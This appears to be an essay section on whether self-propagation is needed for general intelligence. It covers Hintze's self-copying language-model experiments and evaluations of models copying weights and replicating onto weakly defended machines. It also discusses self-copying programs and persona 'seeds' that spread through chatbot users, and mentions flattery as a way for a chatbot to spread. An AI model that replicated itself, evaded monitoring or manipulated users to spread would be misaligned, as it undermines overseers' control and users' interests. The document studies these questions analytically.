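A language model with access to the file that holds its weights could reproduce by copying the file. This takes few resources and no training, and each copy can make further copies. Hintze argues that this kind of replication can't lead to evolution, because selection needs inherited differences. Copies of the same file have no such differences, so if half of them ran on computers that lost power, the survivors would be no better suited to their surroundings than the ones that stopped.

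Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to push mutation rates toward zero, even though some mutation could help a lineage later. Suppose one parent makes 20 perfect copies and a rival makes 20 copies, six of which have fatal errors, leaving it with 14 working offspring. If both lines continue like this, the first parent's descendants will outnumber the rival's by about 35 to 1 after ten generations. The rival's line may die out before it produces a useful mutation. A language model can be copied perfectly, but organisms never reach that point, partly because accurate copying takes time and energy.

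In one version of his experiment, Hintze made the weights themselves the genome. Each model produced a program that copied its weights and changed a few at random. He ran 400 populations at four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, using the falling-blocks game. Scores rose from 50 per cent to an average of 57 to 60 per cent and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

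Another 12 populations at that rate stopped mutating. In each, a mutation had changed the instruction that altered the weights, so that the computer treated most of it as a comment and skipped it. Models with this change made perfect copies of themselves and took over. When Hintze ran 80 more populations in which perfect copies counted as failures, all died out.

So a model that copied its own file would replicate very well but fail the Darwinian test of life. Hintze suggests that a model might avoid this problem by copying its weights and then training the copy on texts that it had inherited and altered. He did not test this idea, and he thinks "Lamarckian self-modification" describes it better than Darwinian evolution, since the offspring would inherit what their parents had learned.

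Which of these counts as self-propagation depends on what has to continue. File copying preserves a model exactly. Breeding allows a lineage to adapt, but traits that selection doesn't reward gradually disappear. Hintze ends his paper by asking any AI that reads it not to make itself evolve, partly because after enough generations its descendants would no longer be the same model.

### Teaching a child

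The tiny networks had nothing to pass on except the genome and a few extras. To find out whether a real language model could pass on what it had learned, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available, with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. That was too much computation to repeat for each child, so Hintze instead trained a new network, starting from random weights, on text that the parent had generated. The parent was too small to write a genome, so he first had to train it to produce one.

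The child learned to reproduce long before it learned most of its parent's other skills. After training on two billion tokens, it produced a working genome 13 times out of 16, and 11 of those were exact copies, but its other abilities were much weaker than its parent's.

| | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming attempts that worked | 81% | 39% |
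| Medium programming attempts that worked | 64% | 14% |
| Hard programming attempts that worked | 34% | 0% |

On seven standard tests, the child kept about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. For example, on a test with four options, where guessing gives 25 per cent, if the parent scored 55 per cent, the child would score about 35.

This child took about two days to train on a rented processor, which Hintze prices at 100 to 200 dollars, or three days on a consumer graphics card. He estimates that a child trained on ten billion tokens would have about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge and take 10 to 16 days to train. Training 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. More training might not close the gap between child and parent. The curve that best fits his results levels off when the child has about 41 per cent of its parent's advantage,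 although a straight line fits them as well.

The experiment doesn't show that a line of these models could last. Hintze counted a genome as working if it wrote the right programs, without training a new model from each genome. He did train one grandchild, using a genome from a child with less training, but none of the grandchild's offspring worked. He expects each generation to lose more of the original model's knowledge.

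### Large models and their own weights

Most research on self-replication in AI concerns capable models that copy weight files. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 tasks that a model would need to complete to replicate itself. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

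Passing these tests is easier than replicating. The tasks are simplified, and a model outside the laboratory would have to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. The UK AI Security Institute does not claim that a model which passed every component task could replicate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

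Later tests covered the whole sequence. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the safety group Palisade Research found in 2026 that leading models' success rate against computers with weak defences had risen from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the models' size would reveal them on a business network with even moderate monitoring.

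*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with much smaller models. These could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments don't show self-replication because the model in control was running elsewhere. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that Anthropic does not claim to have shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

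These figures matter for safety, but they give the self-propagation criterion little support. The success rates rose as models became better at programming and related skills, which suggests that general ability helps a model to replicate. This does not show that general intelligence depends on the ability to replicate, as the criterion requires.

In the Palisade tests, open-weight models copied their own weights. Models such as Claude and GPT have no access to theirs, so the researchers had them install the weights of a Qwen model instead. A Claude model that succeeded had most of the skill needed to replicate but produced no copy of itself. If Anthropic gave it access to its own weights, it could copy itself, and its reasoning would be unchanged. Someone who refuses to call a model AGI only because it can't replicate would therefore have to accept that changing a file permission could make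 it AGI.

A defender of the criterion would probably answer that copying a file is too trivial to be the right kind of self-propagation. That is reasonable, but the defender then abandons the claim that intelligence requires replication as such. The defender has to say what else is required, and will probably turn to self-maintenance or self-production.

### Replication without intelligence

O'Reilly also pointed out that malware has been copying itself between computers for decades. Nobody concluded that it was intelligent. Hintze's smallest models are a stronger example because they are language models, built from the same kinds of parts as GPT and trained the same way, to predict the next piece of text. They reproduce, and their offspring inherit their mutations, but the first of them has learned only one text and could not give a useful answer if asked for the capital of France.

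Replication is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence, and neither is Darwinian evolution, since the populations that evolved became better at copying and learned nothing else. This is a problem for anyone who, like Bruiger, defines intelligence as the ability to survive. They would have to count the model that lost its attention layer as a success, because it reproduced using far fewer resources than its ancestor.

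A language model that copies itself without being intelligent doesn't refute the self-propagation criterion, which says that a system must replicate or maintain itself to be intelligent, not that every system that does so is intelligent. Refuting the criterion would take an intelligent system that does neither, and the two sides disagree about whether any existing machine is one.

Hintze's results weaken one argument for the criterion, which is that pressure to reproduce produces intelligence wherever it acts, because intelligence evolved in creatures that had to survive and reproduce. In these experiments, that pressure produced more efficient and more accurate copying. The models lost the story's words and some of their facts because remembering them did not lead to more offspring. This fits the view that selection favours intelligence only where intelligence helps, though a few hundred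 generations of tiny networks in a very simple environment are limited evidence. On Earth, intelligence took billions of years to evolve, and most lineages never became intelligent.

F. M. De Collibus argued in 2023 that language models are not alive, partly because a model's fluency is not evidence of life. Hintze accepts this point but rejects the conclusion. By the same reasoning, even if a model meets some definition of life, as Hintze thinks his small models do, that is not evidence that it can think.

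### Depending on a host

Someone could object that Hintze's models don't really reproduce themselves, because they depend on a computer, software, and the box, none of which they made. The objection uses the definition Hintze chose, which requires a "self-sustaining" system.

Hintze replies that no known organism meets such a strict standard. Every living thing needs materials, energy, space and physical laws that suit its way of reproducing. Humans need a mate and must get certain amino acids from food because their bodies can't make them. A virus depends on a host cell for its entire metabolism and the machinery that copies it. Even von Neumann's self-copying patterns depend on the rules of their grid. Hintze considers viruses and humans clearly alive, so he concludes that depending on things it didn't make can't disqualify a language model.

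This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a replicator must build itself from nothing. But humans and viruses depend on their surroundings in different ways. A person takes in amino acids as material, and her own cells make the enzymes that use them. A virus needs a host cell to build its copies. Hintze's models are like the virus, as he says, because the box runs the program, carries out the training and samples the offspring. The genome specifies what to build, but software that people wrote does most of the building.

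Jaeger can therefore reject the models without setting a condition that no organism could meet, since Rosen's closure requires only that an organism produce the components that produce it. Bacteria and humans meet this condition, while viruses and language models don't. This implies that viruses are not alive in the full sense, which many biologists already believe. If the question is whether Hintze's models are alive, the dispute over dependence becomes a dispute over whether viruses are alive, which his experiments can't settle.

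The box also differs from a host cell because Hintze designed it to run genomes, whereas cells did not evolve to serve viruses. He also had an AI write the first genome. He took care to leave reproduction to the models. The box never inspects a genome or determines what an offspring will be, and it applies the same rules to every model. He leaves open how such a replicator could arise without a designer, though simpler self-copying programs have arisen by themselves in other experiments.

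Whether a system makes its own machinery matters much less for general intelligence. People with Gaucher disease have a genetic fault that leaves them with too little of one working enzyme, and many of them receive a manufactured version by infusion. Nobody thinks they reason any worse because a factory makes what other people's cells make for themselves. If doctors could one day supply every enzyme this way, a patient would depend on outside machinery much as a virus does, but she could still reason.

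## The view that language models already propagate through people

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks living things normally depend on outside machinery. Like defenders of the self-propagation criterion, he links intelligence to life and life to persistence. But he considers language models generally intelligent, and on his account they persist too, through the people who make and use them.

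Agüera y Arcas made the claim about AGI first. In 2023, he and Norvig predicted in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that people would come to see the language models of the day as the first true AGIs. They compared them to ENIAC, which was slow by modern standards but was the first general-purpose electronic computer. Earlier AI systems did only the tasks engineers had trained them to do, while language models could handle a wide range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of data. Above all, they could learn a new task from an instruction. For example, a user could invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, and a model could offer "love" and "hate". Gary Marcus rejected the claim a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

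None of this involves survival. The essay even gives a reason to reject the criterion. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish empirical critics, who predict that a certain kind of system will fail a test, from prescriptive critics, who say that a system that passes still doesn't count because people built it the wrong way. They reject prescriptive criticism and say that if a test is too easy, critics should improve it. Denying that a model is AGI only because people keep it running is a prescriptive criticism.

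### Kidneys and cochlear implants

In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes that real AI seemingly arrived in 2021 with LaMDA, a Google model trained to predict the next word. According to Penguin Random House's summary, the book's main idea is that prediction is fundamental to intelligence, to the brain and to life itself. An animal that eats fruit, for example, does better if it can predict from a fruit's colour whether it is ripe. On this theory of life, living things predict because prediction helps them persist.

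A reader, lukasl, who summarized the book online, says it describes life as a computational process that emerges from selection for dynamic stability. Something is dynamically stable if it lasts by constantly renewing itself, as a population of rabbits does even though each rabbit soon dies. In *Life, Intelligence, and Consciousness*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) bases the link between life and computation on von Neumann's self-copying machine. He argues that a machine that builds whatever a description specifies is a general-purpose computer that handles atoms instead of symbols, so anything that reproduces this way also computes.

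Agüera y Arcas defines living and intelligent things by what they do, because the same computation can run on different materials. A kidney filters urea out of the blood, and a cochlear implant turns sound into nerve signals. The implant can't grow or reproduce, but there are more implants every year. A kidney can't reproduce without the rest of the body either. In 1981 the astronomer Robert Jastrow called people "the reproductive organs of the computer". Agüera y Arcas thinks this is only half right, because making computers also takes other machines, and people in today's cities would starve without tractors and irrigation pumps. Since people and machines build each other, he counts them together as one living system.

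Agüera y Arcas sees AI as the latest in a series of partnerships. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria that moved into another cell. Biologists call such a merger symbiogenesis. Bownds (2026) reports that Agüera y Arcas regards combining human thought with AI as a similar step.

If he is right, language models are part of a larger system that propagates itself. But this meets the criterion by counting the larger system, rather than the model, as the self. A kidney also belongs to a self-propagating body, and that doesn't make the kidney intelligent. He still calls the models generally intelligent for the reason he gave in 2023, which is the range of things they can do.

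### Programs that begin to copy themselves

The evidence for his link between life and computation comes partly from an experiment that Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues reported in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Ten of a byte's 256 possible values were instructions in BFF, a very simple programming language. These instructions move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or repeat a section of code. Most of the other values do nothing.

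The computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, and runs it for a limited number of steps. It then cuts the string in half and puts both halves back. The instructions can write anywhere on the string, so a program can alter itself or its partner. The computer never scores, adds, or removes programs.

Usually, little happens for a long time. Then a program may appear that copies itself over its partner. No rule rewards it for this, but the soup now contains two copies of it and one fewer of another program. If every copy overwrote a different program in each round, 17 doublings would fill the soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by compressing the contents of the soup, since a file full of copies shrinks far more than a file of random bytes.

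Takeovers happened in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The control runs tested whether luck at the start or random mutation could explain this.

| Type of run | Rounds | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with a few mutations | 16,000 | 40% |
| The same without mutations | 16,000 | About the same |
| No mutations, and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random start, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
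| One handwritten replicator added, stopped early | 128 | 22% |

The handwritten replicator, present from the start, took over in roughly a fifth of the short runs. If chance replicators did as well, the 0.3 per cent figure suggests that about 14 soups in 1,000 contained one at or near the start, far too few to explain 400 takeovers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

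A later paper co-written by Agüera y Arcas weakens this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect a replicator in *BFF* as soon as it appears, before it takes over. They then compared the soup with a computer that wrote random programs and tested each one. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million tested programs on average, while the computer took 29 million using purely random bytes. But when an average of half the bytes were instructions, the computer took only 450,000. Another small change, which made it easier to copy a program exactly onto its neighbour, reduced this to 94,000.

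The soup's advantage over random bytes may therefore come mainly from filling itself with instructions. When Knierim and colleagues also drew random bytes in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover, they needed 1.7 million programs, about a third as many as the soup needed. This fits an older result that *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes, in which John Koza found self-copying Lisp programs by random search.

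*Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), Complexity Digest's announcement of one of his talks, says that digital life evolves through symbiosis, when small replicators merge into bigger ones, and not through random mutation and selection as Darwinian theory usually presumes. Knierim and colleagues tested the role of merging by cancelling any interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the strictest of the ordinary limits, but they could no longer take over the soup. So in BFF, merging helps replicators spread but isn't needed to produce them. Knierim and colleagues still think that living things benefit greatly from combining genes, but no longer consider BFF a good model of how.

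Replicators don't arise in every system that can compute. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none appeared in billions of executions, although handwritten ones took over when the researchers added them. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which may be too long to arise by chance.

The experiment shows that self-copying can begin without anybody selecting for it, but it provides much less evidence about intelligence. A typical replicator in the soup is a short loop that copies one byte at a time, regardless of what its partner contains. It computes, but it doesn't predict anything about its surroundings, and Agüera y Arcas thinks prediction is what intelligence is for.

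### Ideas that outlive their author

Another possible criterion is whether what a system produces survives. In a December 2024 blog post, Solmaz defines an AGI as an autonomous system that generates new information which can survive and spread, and does so faster than a human can. A piece of information survives as long as people or machines keep copying it, using it or referring to it. Euclid's *Elements* has lasted more than 2,000 years, while most automatically written web pages disappear quickly.

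AI-written code could meet much of this definition. If a language-model agent writes a program that reads an obsolete kind of map file, and 300 other programs rely on it for the next ten years, then the program is new, has survived and has spread. A proof that mathematicians keep citing would qualify too. Models write so quickly that they could outpace a person even if only a small fraction of their work lasted, and Solmaz counts the output of every running copy together. The work may not count as "autonomous", though, because somebody probably asked for the map program.

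Solmaz also gives a formula for a system's "informational fitness":

$$\mathrm{IF} = \sum_{i} K(x_i \mid U_{i-1})\, L_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the system's $i$-th output, $U_{i-1}$ is all the information that existed before it, and $L_i$ is the output's expected lifetime. $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. It measures the output's novelty as the length of the shortest program that could produce it from that earlier information. A copy of something that already exists scores almost nothing, because a very short program can copy it.

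The formula doesn't fit the idea behind it very well. Random noise has the highest possible novelty, so a forgotten backup full of random digits would score better than the map program if it were larger and lasted as long. The shortest proof of a famous conjecture, however, would get almost no credit for novelty, even if nobody had found it for 300 years. Once mathematicians have stated the conjecture, a short program could try every possible proof in order of length and print the first that works. That program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but $K$ doesn't depend on running time.

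Solmaz wanted a measure of novelty because viruses copy themselves very successfully but are obviously not intelligent. In his account, a virus mutates at random and its surroundings select which variants survive, so the virus deserves little credit for what is new, while an AI that designed many successful viruses would deserve a lot.

This definition is quite different from the self-propagation criterion because it requires the work to survive, not the worker. Euclid is dead, and a company could delete a model the day after the model wrote the map program without affecting the program's future. The survival of work also isn't a very reliable sign of ability. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts. If Brod had obeyed, most of Kafka's work would have disappeared, but Kafka would have been just as intelligent.

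### Personas that spread through users

Most of what a chatbot writes does nothing to recreate it. But in 2025, some users began to post text meant to recreate a particular persona, the character that a model adopts in a conversation. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez described what she found in hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit. From about April, many users reported that ChatGPT had "awakened". They posted its manifestos, which often dealt with consciousness, recursion and spirals, so Lopez called the characters Spiral Personas. Nearly all the cases she found began with the model GPT-4o.

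Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are longer records of one particular persona, which a user can load into a new conversation or another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. There is therefore some evidence for each step of a process in which a model helps write a seed, a user posts it, another user pastes it into a chatbot, and a similar persona appears.

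Her evidence is a large collection of examples, not a survey, so it can't show how common the personas were. She also found few full transcripts, so it's hard to know how often the suggestion to spread a persona appeared in the user's messages before the model's. She suspects that an update to ChatGPT on 27 March 2025 caused the sudden growth, but she infers this from the timing.

The idea that the personas try to spread is conjecture. Lopez considers that they might be friends seeking company, parasites, or enemies preparing a takeover. She thinks the most likely explanation is that most of them are parasitic without any plan, because text that happens to get reposted becomes more common. One commenter objected that the users might believe they were helping conscious beings in trouble, and compared her approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning that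 Christians believe it is true. This objection is a good reason to study what the users believe, but it is compatible with her explanation, since a text can spread by persuading people.

*Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, argues that the underlying pattern of ideas and text is what replicates, and that the persona is only a symptom. If so, a persona could express only goodwill while the pattern behind it harmed users. The reply predicts that different variants will develop for different routes of transmission, such as public posts and long private relationships. It adds that personas still looking much the same in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection.

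On this account, a language model doesn't spread when its personas do. Posting a manifesto creates no new copies of GPT-4o, and a seed that works on a competitor's model may help the competitor. Personas spread in much the same way that chain letters have for more than a century.

A better example of a model persisting through people is GPT-4o. OpenAI retired it in August 2025, many users protested, and the company brought it back within days. The model's behaviour had helped make those users fond of it. But the same thing happened with a soft drink in 1985, when Coca-Cola replaced its original recipe, customers protested, and the company brought the old drink back within three months.

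### Wheat, laptops and mitochondria

The drink illustrates a general problem for the view. Wheat now grows on more than 200 million hectares because people want to eat it, and laptops have multiplied because people want to use them. If being wanted were enough for self-propagation, almost anything people kept buying would meet the criterion, so the criterion couldn't help anyone decide which things are intelligent.

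Agüera y Arcas can accept that laptops propagate, since he already counts technology as part of life. He can add that laptops are less intelligent than language models because they do less by themselves. That is reasonable, but it distinguishes laptops from language models by range of ability rather than by propagation.

Many living things depend on partners, so a critic can't rule out that language models propagate just because people do everything for them. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes of their own and can't live outside a cell. Commercial turkeys are now too heavy to mate naturally, but they still reproduce because farmers inseminate them artificially. Hintze makes a similar point about viruses.

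Turkeys and mitochondria, however, carry out much of their own reproduction. A fertilised turkey egg needs only warmth, air and some turning to develop into a bird. A mitochondrion copies its few genes and divides, using proteins that the cell supplies. A laptop in a shop does nothing to make the next laptop. Whether something propagates itself or is merely propagated therefore seems to depend on what it contributes to the process, and it can contribute in several ways.

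| | Attracts the help it needs | Holds its own blueprint | Does the work of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Yes, by being useful | No | No |
| Wheat | Yes, by being edible | Yes | Yes, once somebody sows it |
| Replicator in the soup | Doesn't need to | Yes | Yes, on a computer that runs it |
| Spiral Persona | Yes, by persuading users | Partly, in a seed or spore | No, users and models do it |
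| Language model | Yes, by being useful | Yes, in its weights | Rarely, though agents have done it in tests |

Language models fall somewhere between laptops and wheat in how far they propagate through people. They also help make their successors, which laptops do only as tools that people use, though this continues the model family rather than the individual model.

The comparison with mitochondria also requires dependence in both directions, but for now people depend much less on language models than the models depend on people. A human cell that lost all its mitochondria would soon run short of energy. If every language model disappeared tomorrow, many companies would struggle badly for a few weeks, but people would still be able to eat, breathe and have children. People may come to depend more on the models, as they came to depend on tractors.

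### Measuring a system's own contribution

Knierim and colleagues found a way to measure this for programs in the soup. Their test places a program beside random bytes and runs the pair. It then takes whatever is in the partner's place, puts that beside new random bytes, and runs it again, five times in all. The test repeats this chain nine times and counts how many of the 64 bytes still agree in at least three of the results. A count of 48 or more is considered replication. The partners are different every time, so only a program that copies itself is likely to pass.

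Researchers can't run the same test on language models, because random partners would do nothing useful for them. They could instead keep the same kind of users and change the text. Suppose that 2,000 people see a seed, one in 1,000 pastes it into a chatbot, and the persona appears in half of those attempts. The seed produces 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 1 new persona on average, which is just enough to keep the number of personas steady if each one leads to one similar post. If an ordinary prompt posted in the same places led to 0.2 new personas, the seed's wording would account for the other 0.8.

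Such an experiment could show how much difference the text makes, but it couldn't divide the credit between the text and the people, because spreading requires both a seed and users. Similarly, if a bank box opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's key, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the opening each key did.

Even a good measurement of this kind would not measure intelligence. A company could probably make its chatbot spread faster by training it to flatter people. For example, a chatbot that praised every business plan might win more users than one that found the mistakes. It would then contribute more to its own spread despite being worse at judging the plans.
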